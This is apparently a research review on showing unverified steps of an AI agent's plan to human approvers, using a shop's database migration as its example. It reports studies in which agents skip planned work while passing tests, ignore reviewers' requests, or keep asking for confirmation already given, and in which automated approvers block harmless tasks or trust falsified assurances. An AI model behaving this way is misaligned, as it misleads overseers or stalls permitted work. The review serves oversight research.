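| The reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| *What do you do if you can't verify one part in time?* | | |
| Block the change until someone resolves the uncertainty | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
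| Approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

More reviewers said they would run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic in AI-written changes (65.0%) than in human-written ones (52.1%). But they were less willing to treat passing tests as sufficient when the change was AI-written.

Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 64 mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as undocumented constraints or effects on other parts of the system. The shop's marketing service and its promise to its erased customers would both fall into this group. Another 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including superficial tests. Reviewers also wanted someone to answer for the change. For AI-written changes, 33.9% chose a person's statement that they could explain and maintain the change as among the most useful things to receive in advance, compared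 with 16.3% for human-written changes.

These answers are self-reported, and the developers in the interviews described looser habits. The reviewers preferred their own reasoning as evidence, but it also has limits. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* who never thought of a class starting exactly when another ended could reason carefully about every other case and still approve the fault.

The question about uncertainty also made the decision easier than usual, because respondents learned from it that one part of the change remained unverified. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew only that the checks were incomplete and had to work out which requirement the checks had missed.

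## How should the unverified part be shown to the approver?

Rahman and colleagues told the reviewers in the survey question that part of a change was unverified. An approval screen could show the shop's manager the same information in five formats, alone or combined.

| Format | What the manager would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single percentage | "83% of steps checked" | It doesn't identify the other 17% |
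| Mark on every item | "Rehearsed", "command text only" or "not checked" beside each step | The search indexes get as much space as the deletion |
| List of gaps, ordered by consequence | The deletion, then the email, then smaller gaps | Somebody has to judge the consequences |
| Shading | Darker colours on steps with less checking | A colour gives no reason |
| Statement in words | "Nobody has checked the email or the deletion" | One sentence can name only a few gaps |

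Most tests of such displays used spreadsheets, charts or code. Waypoint, a planning tool from November 2026, is the closest match to an agent's approval screen.

### Colours for tested cells

A spreadsheet shows a value as soon as the user enters a formula, and a wrong value looks as finished as a right one. Gregg Rothermel, Margaret Burnett and colleagues developed a method called "What You See Is What You Test" (WYSIWYT), which colours the border of each cell according to how far the user has tested it. Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues (2006), in *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology*, explain the marks with a spreadsheet that works out whether an order of pens and paper clips fits an office's budget:

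1. Every cell that refers to other cells starts with a red border, which means untested.
2. The user looks at the final cell, decides that its value is right for the current inputs, and ticks it.
3. The formula in that cell has two branches, and only one of them produced the value. The border therefore turns purple, between red and blue.
4. The cells that fed into the value become bluer too. A cell turns fully blue once ticked values have covered all its links to other cells.
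5. A question mark in a cell means that ticking its value would add coverage.
6. If the user changes a formula, the affected cells lose some of their blue.

Two of these rules would help the shop. A purple border on step 5 would show that only one of its two outcomes occurred on Monday, so the repair script never ran. Step 3 would have stopped being blue on Wednesday, when the developer added the column for delivery notes.

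*WYSIWYT testing in the spreadsheet paradigm* (Rothermel, Cook and colleagues, 2000) reports that people who used the colour-coded method tested more effectively and efficiently, even without training in the theory behind it. They were also significantly less overconfident, which may partly explain why they tested better. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko and colleagues, 2011) concludes from this and a later experiment that immediate feedback about values raises overconfidence unless it comes with feedback about correctness. The summary "12 steps, 0 problems found" could similarly make an approver overconfident.

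Better testing did not always lead to better spreadsheets. In the early experiments, participants used an unfamiliar research program and did not create their own spreadsheets. *An empirical evaluation of a testing and debugging methodology for Excel* (2006) removed both limitations and found no effect on the correctness of the spreadsheets people created. However, participants needed significantly less effort and rated the method's help very positively.

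One possible reason is that the colours depend on the user's own ticks, so a mistaken tick still turns a border blue. Ko and colleagues cite studies in which 5% to 23% of users' judgments about values were wrong, and users accepted wrong values much more often than they rejected right ones. The shop's step 5 would likewise turn blue because the record counts match. A mark therefore has to include what the check compared.

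WYSIWYT also gave an overview of testing in a "percent tested" bar above the cells, according to *End-User Software Engineering*, an article about the project. The colours showed which parts were untested, and a Help-Me-Test button searched for inputs that would test them. The published results cover the method as a whole, so they don't show how useful the bar would have been alone.

In the second experiment in *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko told some participants what percentage of earlier participants had made an error in the same task. The warning reduced overconfidence but reduced errors only somewhat. Participants learned that errors were common, but not where to look for them. Telling the manager that "plans like this often fail" would have the same limit, whereas "nobody has checked the deletion" gives the manager a place to start.

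### Missing values in charts

Chart designers also have to decide how to show missing information. *Visualization of missing data* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Song and Szafir with bar charts and line graphs. Some versions replaced missing values with estimates that were highlighted, faded or annotated, while others left the values out. Participants had more confidence and a better impression of the data when the estimates were highlighted. Breaking a graph's continuity made the data seem worse and could bias how people read it. *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* (2021) reports that leaving values out led to wrong answers when participants compared statistics or looked for trends.

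*Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025) summarises a different result for confidence, from a study by Sarma and colleagues. They calculated that, after estimating an average from a chart, an average participant had a 64% chance of reporting confidence of at least 3 on a five-point scale if the chart left missing values out, and a 52% chance if it filled them with the mean. The chance was lower still if the chart showed how uncertain the estimates were. They had expected missing values to make people less confident. When participants estimated trends instead, the displays made no significant difference to their confidence.

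Omission lowered confidence in one experiment and was associated with the highest confidence in the other. The tasks and charts differed, which may explain the conflict, but neither experiment supports leaving a gap blank. *To Measure What Isn't There* (2025) notes that evaluations of missing-data displays still need to be more realistic and general.

Song and Szafir's result also suggests a risk in filling gaps. If the shop's screen said "Deletion: expected to succeed", highlighted as a prediction, the manager might feel more confident than the prediction deserved. Their result is about charts, so applying it to plans is an inference. If it holds, it would be better to say "not checked" and keep any prediction separate from the results of checks.

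### Highlighting uncertain code

Shading directs attention, so its value depends on whether it marks the parts that need attention. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each tried to correct three pieces of faulty code written by an OpenAI model of the time, with up to ten minutes for each piece. One piece had no highlights. Another had highlights on tokens (words or parts of words) to which the model had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change.

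To predict those changes, the researchers first had nine other programmers correct the same code, with six working on each task. The researchers then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text.

| Average result | No highlights | Low model probability | Likely to need a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
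| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers kept | | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens that programmers kept | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Highlights based on the model's probabilities did not help. Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on code likely to be changed than with the probability highlights, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

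One task shows why the two methods differed. The code was supposed to convert a number to base 7, but it added an unwanted zero to every answer. The method based on the model's low probabilities highlighted correct words such as "if" and "return", while the other method highlighted only the zero. A model may also give a variable's name a low probability simply because many other names would work.

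The last row of the table shows a risk for approval screens. When highlights marked likely changes, programmers left more of the unhighlighted code alone than they did without highlights. This was mostly sensible, since the highlights covered the main errors. But in the base 7 task, deleting the zero was enough to pass every test, and the code still failed in one unusual case. Highlights would be more dangerous if they missed the most serious gap in a plan.

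Participants found exact probabilities distracting and preferred shading. They also asked for explanations of why the tool had highlighted something. The better method benefited from corrections that other programmers had already made to the same code, which a new plan would not have.

Later work gives mixed evidence on whether a model's uncertainty can replace such corrections. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) found a strong negative correlation between uncertainty and correctness, using measures adapted from research on ordinary text. But *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) studied four open-source models on three benchmarks and found that incorrect programs often had token-level confidence comparable to correct ones. Selecting programs by uncertainty did not consistently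 make the selected set more accurate.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) argues for warnings on specific lines, because a warning about a whole answer leaves the developer to verify all of it. The same argument applies to plans, but these newer results are about models' estimates of their own uncertainty, not whether people catch more errors. Until those estimates are more dependable, it is safer to base a plan's shading on the trace.

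### A plan designed for review

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint after interviewing ten practitioners and finding that six of them skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through with little review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another read at most a page and later estimated that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Repeated confirmations had trained a third practitioner to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

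Five people had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the change or expected to inspect the result. Neither reason would apply to the shop's email or deletion.

Waypoint replaces the agent's free-form plan with a structured document that includes:

- **Scope:** what the plan should achieve and what it leaves out. The agent also lists the sources it inspected and those it could not reach.
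- **Assumptions:** each one rests on the project's files, a named outside source, a later check, or only the agent's assertion. If the files don't support an assumption, the agent must link it to a later check or state what happens if it is false.
- **Decisions:** the important choices, with reasons and rejected alternatives.
- **Acceptance criteria:** the conditions that each phase must meet. The agent names a command or test for each criterion it can check and leaves the others to a person.

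Technical details stay hidden until the reviewer opens them. Reviewers can comment on any passage, edit the text, add criteria or reject an assumption. Waypoint treats assumptions that nobody rejects as accepted. This avoids another series of automatic "yes" clicks, but it gives an assumption nobody read the same status as one the reviewer considered.

Sixteen developers compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan mode of either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Each reviewed two plans for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one in Waypoint and one in plan mode. One plan was for a trash folder that let users recover bookmarks, and the other was for arranging lists by hand.

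| Measure | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time for review and revision | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Separate comments, questions and requests | 83 | 54 |
| Of these, about tests, criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Of these, about required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Reported control (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Reported ability to judge assumptions (out of 5) | 3.81 | 3.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |

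The times include the agent's revisions, so they overstate how long people spent reading. But reviewers did ask more about tests and evidence, as an approver should, making 20 such requests with Waypoint and six without it. Their reported workload didn't differ significantly between the tools. Review remained selective, and in seven of the 32 sessions the developer raised nothing.

Fifteen of the 16 developers said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a three-question quiz showed no significant difference. The quiz might have missed an improvement in their understanding of the plan itself, because it was short and two of the questions were about the unfamiliar software.

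Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans without human help. Every result passed every test of the requested features, and so did 16 results that agents produced without any plan. The tests therefore couldn't distinguish the two tools. They also missed serious omissions. For example, one agent with an ordinary plan passed every test despite skipping the planned changes to the web and mobile apps.

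The researchers also traced 51 requests that developers had added to the plans. The agents followed 31 of 33 in Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in ordinary plans. Most of the failures in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final verification or delivery in small steps. Waypoint's instructions required agents to record evidence for each criterion they could check, so those instructions may have improved follow-through as much as the review did. Carrying out a Waypoint plan also took longer (21.7 minutes against 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 against $3.29).

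The study measured what reviewers did, what they reported and whether agents followed their requests. It did not measure how many errors reviewers caught. The researchers planted none in the plans, and the developers never inspected the finished work. The greater willingness to approve could reflect better plans or the kind of reassurance that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed when confidence rose more than accuracy.

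### Two approval screens for the shop

The first screen uses a count and a general statement:

> **Move customer records to the new database**
>
> 10 of 12 steps checked, no problems found.
>
> Approve | Send back

The second begins with the two irreversible steps and gives the state of every step:

> **Move customer records to the new database**
>
> **Nobody has checked two irreversible steps: deleting the old database and emailing 40,000 customers.** The old database has changed since Monday's rehearsal.

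| Step | Check so far | What would settle the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Delete the old database (irreversible) | Not checked | After step 9, restore a backup of the new database and compare every record with the old one |
| 11. Email 40,000 customers (irreversible) | Not checked | Compare the recipients with the customer list, and send the email to five employees |
| Repair script, which deletes and reloads records if step 5 finds a difference | Never ran | Remove a record from a fresh copy and run the script |
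| 3. Create the tables | Rehearsed Monday; the old database has gained a column since then | Update the step and rehearse steps 1 to 8 on a fresh copy |
| 4. Load the records | Rehearsed Monday without outside services; the marketing service can read the live database | Connect the copy to a stand-in that logs what the marketing service would receive |
| 9. Switch the nightly backup | Agent reports reading the command; effect not checked | Back up the copy and restore it |
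| 10. Open the firewall to the delivery company | Agent reports reading the command; effect not checked | Ask the person who manages the firewall which connections the command allows |
| 5. Compare the number of records | Rehearsed Monday; numbers matched, contents not compared | Compare the contents |
| 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 | Rehearsed Monday, no fault | No known gap |

> The agent read the database and the website's code. It did not read customers' letters or staff email.
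>
> Approve | Send back

A program could fill in most of the middle column from the trace, a comparison of Monday's copy with the live database, and a list of the services with access. Someone at the shop would have to say which actions are irreversible. The agent could propose the last column, but a person should judge whether each check would be enough.

No experiment has compared these two screens. The evidence for each choice comes from other displays.

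| Choice on the second screen | Evidence for it | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| "Not checked" instead of a blank | Marking verified headlines too removed the extra belief in unmarked ones | That approvers read plan steps as people read headlines |
| Partial and outdated checks have their own wording | Spreadsheet colours with these features reduced overconfidence in the study by Rothermel and colleagues | That these features caused the reduction, and that words work as well as colours |
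| Irreversible steps come first | Most of the expected loss lies there, and reviewers often read only the beginning | That this order leads to better decisions |
| The marketing service appears by name | People gave too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree | That a name is enough to make the manager think of the vouchers |
| No shading by the model's confidence | The probability highlights tested by Vasconcelos and colleagues did not help | That the result for code holds for plans |
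| Each gap comes with a possible check | Felder and colleagues found more requests for tests and evidence with a structured plan | That this part of the design would have the same effect alone |

The second screen has no overall percentage. A count such as "10 of 12" could do little harm below the list, where the manager would already have seen the gaps. If it were at the top, the manager would read it before any mention of the deletion or the email.

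The screen is long, and the practitioner who stopped after one page might not finish it, so the first sentence mentions the deletion and the email, and five steps with no known gap share a row. A manager who reads only that sentence still learns more than they would from the first screen. For a plan with 50 steps, the designer could collapse the smaller gaps, as Waypoint does with technical detail, while keeping every irreversible action visible. The screen could also show how many entries are hidden, as Caper's coverage lines do for events omitted from a report.

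Leaving out remote possibilities also keeps the list short. The marketing service belongs on the list because it has access to the live database. A warning that "other services may react" would apply to almost every plan, so it would soon become easy to ignore.

Even specific warnings may become less effective when approvers see them many times a day, and more pop-ups are unlikely to help. One of the spreadsheet project's experiments compared notices that users could attend to when they chose with interruptions that demanded an immediate response. Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering* page on the project's experiments lists several reasons to prefer the notices and none to prefer the interruptions. In another of the experiments, described in *End-User Software Engineering*, some people ignored such notices for several minutes, but almost everyone eventually used them.

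A manager who decides in one minute won't have those extra minutes, so the second screen puts its warning in the text above the approval button, without a separate pop-up. The warning also changes with the plan. If the agent had tested the email properly, the opening sentence would name only the deletion, and a plan without such gaps would have no warning. Whether this keeps approvers attentive over months is unknown.

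Showing gaps explicitly could also lead people to refuse sound plans. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an automated approver blocked far more harmless tasks when given predicted effects than when given observed ones. Uncertainty that the approver cannot resolve may thus cause needless refusals. Terraform's "known after apply" reduces this risk by marking only the missing value, not the whole plan. The second screen likewise marks only what is unverified in each step, and it lets the manager ask for one more check instead of rejecting the migration.

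Results with people are more encouraging, though limited. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who saw a list of requirements and assumptions accepted every correct answer. With Waypoint, developers were more willing to approve a plan. Neither experiment measured how often a list of unchecked steps makes people refuse a sound plan. In the shop's case, the approver would be right to send the plan back, because the column for delivery notes is missing.

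Neither screen shows the promise to the erased customers. The last line of the second screen, modelled on Waypoint's list of sources, does show that the agent never read the customers' letters. A manager who remembers the requests could then ask about them, but one who has forgotten them would see nine rows of checks and nothing about the requests.

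## When should an unverified step hold up approval?

An unverified step should hold up approval if checking it further, or adding a way to undo it, would reduce the expected loss by enough to justify the time and money. By that standard, the shop's manager should hold back the email and the deletion but could accept smaller gaps in verification. The manager also has more choices than "Approve" and "Send back".

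| Choice | In the shop's plan | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | All twelve steps run on Thursday | A mistaken deletion is permanent |
| Approve only the rehearsed steps | Steps 1 to 8 run | The nightly backup still copies the old database |
| Ask for one more check | The agent compares the email's recipients with the customer list | It takes time and can miss faults |
| Require a way to undo the step | The shop keeps the old database for a month | Nobody can unsend an email |
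| Refuse | The shop stays on the old database | The shop loses the benefits of the move |

Approving just the rehearsed steps is safe only if the system can stay in the state where the plan stops. Step 10 would be a better stopping point than step 8, because by then the backup would already have switched to the new database.

### Weighing a check against the loss it averts

A check is worth running if:

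cost of the check < p × d × L

Here p is the chance that the step has a fault, d is the chance that the check reveals it, and L is the cost of the fault if nobody finds it. The cost of the check includes the delay. The table takes p and L from the earlier expected-loss estimate. Those values are invented, and so are the figures for the checks.

| Step | p | L | Further check | d | Expected loss averted | Cost of the check |
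|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Build the search indexes | 1% | $1,000 | Rehearse again | 50% | $5 | $50 |
| 11. Email 40,000 customers | 2% | $50,000 | Compare the recipients with the customer list and send a test to five employees | 80% | $800 | $200 |
| 12. Delete the old database | 2% | $2,000,000 | Restore a backup of the new database and compare every record | 90% | $36,000 | $2,000 |

The checks on the email and the deletion are worth doing, but a second rehearsal of the search indexes isn't. Even a step that nobody had checked at all wouldn't be worth checking if so little depended on it.

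Both 2% figures are guesses, but the manager only has to judge whether the true chance is above the break-even point. That point is the cost of the check divided by d × L, which is 0.5% for the email and about 0.1% for the deletion. Showing that a failure rate is as low as 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 clean rehearsals, so the manager has no grounds for skipping the check on the deletion.

Being able to undo the deletion would be better still. The shop could take the old database offline and keep it for a month at a cost of $300. If recovering from a fault during that month costs $20,000 instead of $2 million, and every fault appears within the month, the expected loss falls from $40,000 to $400. The $2,000 check would then prevent only $360 of expected loss and would no longer be worth running. If some faults could take longer to appear, the shop should still run the check before the final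 deletion. A drawback of keeping the old database is that it still holds personal details that customers asked the shop to erase.

The email has no equivalent, though sending it to 100 customers first would limit the damage from most mistakes.

The rule can't put a value on finding a fault that nobody has thought of. Comparing every record would not reveal the vouchers, and it would count the erased customers' records as correctly copied. A check has no value if its result can't change the decision. The missing column, for example, already means the plan has to go back, whatever the other checks show.

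### How often to stop

The closest published model to this rule counts only time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents. These users repeatedly checked the result, searched for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work. The model estimates the expected time for each possible schedule of checks and chooses the fastest. Frequent checks take up the user's time, while infrequent ones mean longer searches and more work to redo.

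In one example, an agent has a 70% chance of getting each of its first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance on each of the next three. After the user confirms step 1, the model schedules confirmations after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the user checks less often as the agent becomes more reliable.

The researchers tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time on average with the scheduled confirmations (228.86 seconds) than with a single confirmation at the end (264.70 seconds). Afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred the scheduled confirmations.

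The benefit of scheduled confirmations depended on when the agent made its mistake. They reduced the time taken by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones. Six of every seven trials contained an error, so the average saving would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent.

A schedule that minimises time could be a poor guide for the shop, whose two most expensive steps come last. In the cooking game, the agent's error was picking a tomato instead of an onion, and correcting it takes only the time to redo the step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work add money and risk to the model and consider mandatory confirmations for high-stakes actions.

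### Default rules for unverified actions

Nobody will do these calculations for every action an agent takes, so designers choose a default for actions that a program cannot verify. Three proposals from 2026 show the drawbacks of different defaults.

The strictest response to an unverified step is to refuse to run it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies silent failures, in which an action takes effect in the wrong way or place without raising an error. For example, an agent may ask to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has gained a line since the agent read it. Edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files that had shifted by one line. Althoubi's alternative finds the right place by matching the surrounding code and refuses the edit if the match is unclear. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

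The strict rule also refused many edits. In files that had changed since the agent read them, it correctly applied 51% of single edits, while a looser matching method correctly applied 98% and made silent errors in 2.3%. Per 100 edits, the strict rule makes about 47 fewer correct edits and avoids about two silent errors. It is worth using if a silent error does more than about 20 times as much harm as a refusal, which is plausible for a customer database but less so for a draft.

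For shell commands, Althoubi's program detected 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of valid ones. When the program stopped checking one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and detection stayed the same, but detection could not have dropped because none of the planted errors was of that type. The checks for faulty syntax and missing programs raised no false alarms, so Althoubi proposes blocking commands that fail those checks and only warning about suspicious options.

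These checks establish only whether an action can run as written, so a correctly typed command to delete the old database would pass even if the database should be kept.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pause, which they call informed abstention. The agent stops before a tool call, names the missing condition and tries to resolve it. Besides the specification gap, in which required information is missing, two conditions trigger a pause:

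- **Verification gap:** the agent can't confirm the current state of the system or whether its last action worked. It runs one limited check, then continues or hands the decision to a person.
- **Authority gap:** the next step makes a commitment or a high-impact change that the user has not explicitly approved. The agent describes the step and its consequences and asks for approval.

One study tested seven models on 120 simulated scenarios in which the agent should stop and 24 in which it should proceed. A program that enforced the pauses blocked 87.5% to 90.8% of the hazardous actions, depending on the model, and let the agent complete 75% to 91.7% of the safe tasks. Only instructing the agent to pause was less reliable. With instructions alone, GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given, so it completed one of the 24 safe tasks, compared with 19 when it had no instructions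 about pausing.

Under this scheme, the new column on Thursday would be a verification gap, and comparing the two databases would settle it. The deletion would be an authority gap. The manager could close that gap by approving the deletion, but nobody would have checked it yet.

Kepler, by contrast, lets unverified actions go ahead. It is a framework for agents that play ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unexplained rules (Wu, 2026). Before each move, Kepler tries to predict the result using the agent's own model of the game. If the result contradicts the prediction, Kepler cancels the rest of the plan. If there is no prediction, it labels the move "UNVERIFIED" and lets it go ahead. Wu acknowledges that missing predictions can allow a mistaken plan to continue.

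With Claude Opus 5, Kepler scored 100 on all 25 public games, but the experiments don't show how much this default contributed. The default suits games, where a bad move usually does little harm and the agent learns from the result. In the shop's plan, the same default would let the agent delete the database, and an accurate label in the log would not prevent it.

### Approving the outcome instead of the command

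Some systems run an action but hold back its effects until a program has checked whether they are allowed. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as a transaction, a group of changes that the system accepts or discards together. It makes file changes in a shadow copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, it examines all the pending effects and where their contents came from.

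Some problems don't show in any single step. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each action is reasonable on its own, but the message may contain information derived from the key. Cordon can trace the message back to the log before releasing it.

The researchers built 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent always caused a harmful effect. Cordon stopped all 45, while defences modelled on existing tools stopped 14 in time and detected five more only afterwards. But the workflows covered five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, such as mass deletions, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar risks. When a person approved every request, the average task time, including the wait for approval, rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. In 15 trials of recovery from a failed step, the agent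 could resume its work every time with Cordon, compared with 12 times for the best alternative based on the version-control program Git.

An outbox would hold the shop's 40,000 emails so that the manager could inspect the actual recipients and text. Once Cordon released the emails, it could record what had happened but not recall them.

The Effect Commit Contract goes further by comparing the result with a list of approved changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system for it called EffectMatch. In their example, a company approves marking an invoice as paid:

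1. The approval lists the permitted change and applies to one execution, one version of the plan and the current state of the data. If the company blocks the supplier in the meantime, the approval becomes void.
2. EffectMatch runs the command in a database transaction without saving the result.
3. It collects the actual changes. Here, an automatic rule in the database has also added a notification.
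4. Because the notification is not on the list, EffectMatch reverses both changes and stops any later steps that depend on them.

EffectMatch also withholds approval if it can't establish that it has seen every relevant change. In the tests, the researchers introduced faults such as missing, duplicated or altered changes.

| Tasks | Correct results saved with EffectMatch | Wrong results saved without an outcome check | Wrong results saved with EffectMatch |
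|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | 9 of 9 | 27 | 0 |
| 12 business tasks | 36 of 36 | 117 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks | 618 of 618 | 492 | 0 |

EffectMatch had the correct list of changes in every test. The researchers wrote the list from the request and the business rules for the first two sets, and used the result of an earlier clean run for the third. The tests show that the comparison works, but not that a busy manager could write a complete list.

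In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol acted as approver for 38 pairs of actions that looked identical beforehand, although one action in each pair had a hidden extra effect. It approved both actions in eight pairs and neither in the other 30, so it let through eight hidden effects and held up 30 harmless actions. Comparing the outcomes distinguished the two actions in all 38 pairs.

If the shop had tied its rehearsals to the state of the database in the same way, Wednesday's new column would have voided Monday's results. The vouchers would probably still have gone out, because the marketing service reacts only after the database has saved the records. For remote services that can't hold a change for inspection, EffectMatch can detect a wrong result and stop the steps that depend on it, but it can't undo the result.

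### Handing approvals to a model

One reason to use an automated approver is that people have limited attention. Anthropic's approver caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, and stricter checks can give a person more requests to read.

But models also rely too readily on reassuring evidence. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies judge whether pieces of C and C++ code contained a security flaw. The models also received notes from a code analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. The falsified notes were either false assurances, which described a safety check that the code lacked, or false alarms, which reported that an existing check was missing or did not work.

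False assurances lowered the models' flaw detection rate by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and improved it for two configurations. One model, Kimi K3, disputed 61% of the false alarms but only 24% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to look for the missing check, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking.

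The models could often have caught these errors. When the researchers asked DeepSeek's chat model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Showing it these results before the audit raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new code. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify seemed to help even more at first, but the gain shrank on new code and was no longer significant.

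An agent's coverage statement is also an assurance, so an automated approver that reads "the backup works" may accept it, just as the auditing models accepted a missing safety check. Giving the approver the trace and having a separate call verify each claim would be safer. This is an inference from code audits, in a study that included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The result doesn't show that people would do better, since people in the scan experiments also missed more cancers when they saw reassuring messages. The shop could let a model approve steps whose failure would do little harm and could be undone, and leave the email and the deletion to the manager. The manager would then have fewer requests to read, but would still need evidence about those two steps.

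### What Article 14 requires

The first paragraph of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including through suitable interface tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

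The people responsible must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that they should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust the output too much. They must be able to disregard or override the output and to intervene or stop the system.

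Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action, and it has no rule about when an unverified step must wait. It sets a required number of reviewers only for certain biometric identification systems. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, two people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

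These obligations do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. Annex III covers uses such as hiring and education but not moving an online shop's customer records, so Article 14 would probably not govern the manager's decision even after those dates.
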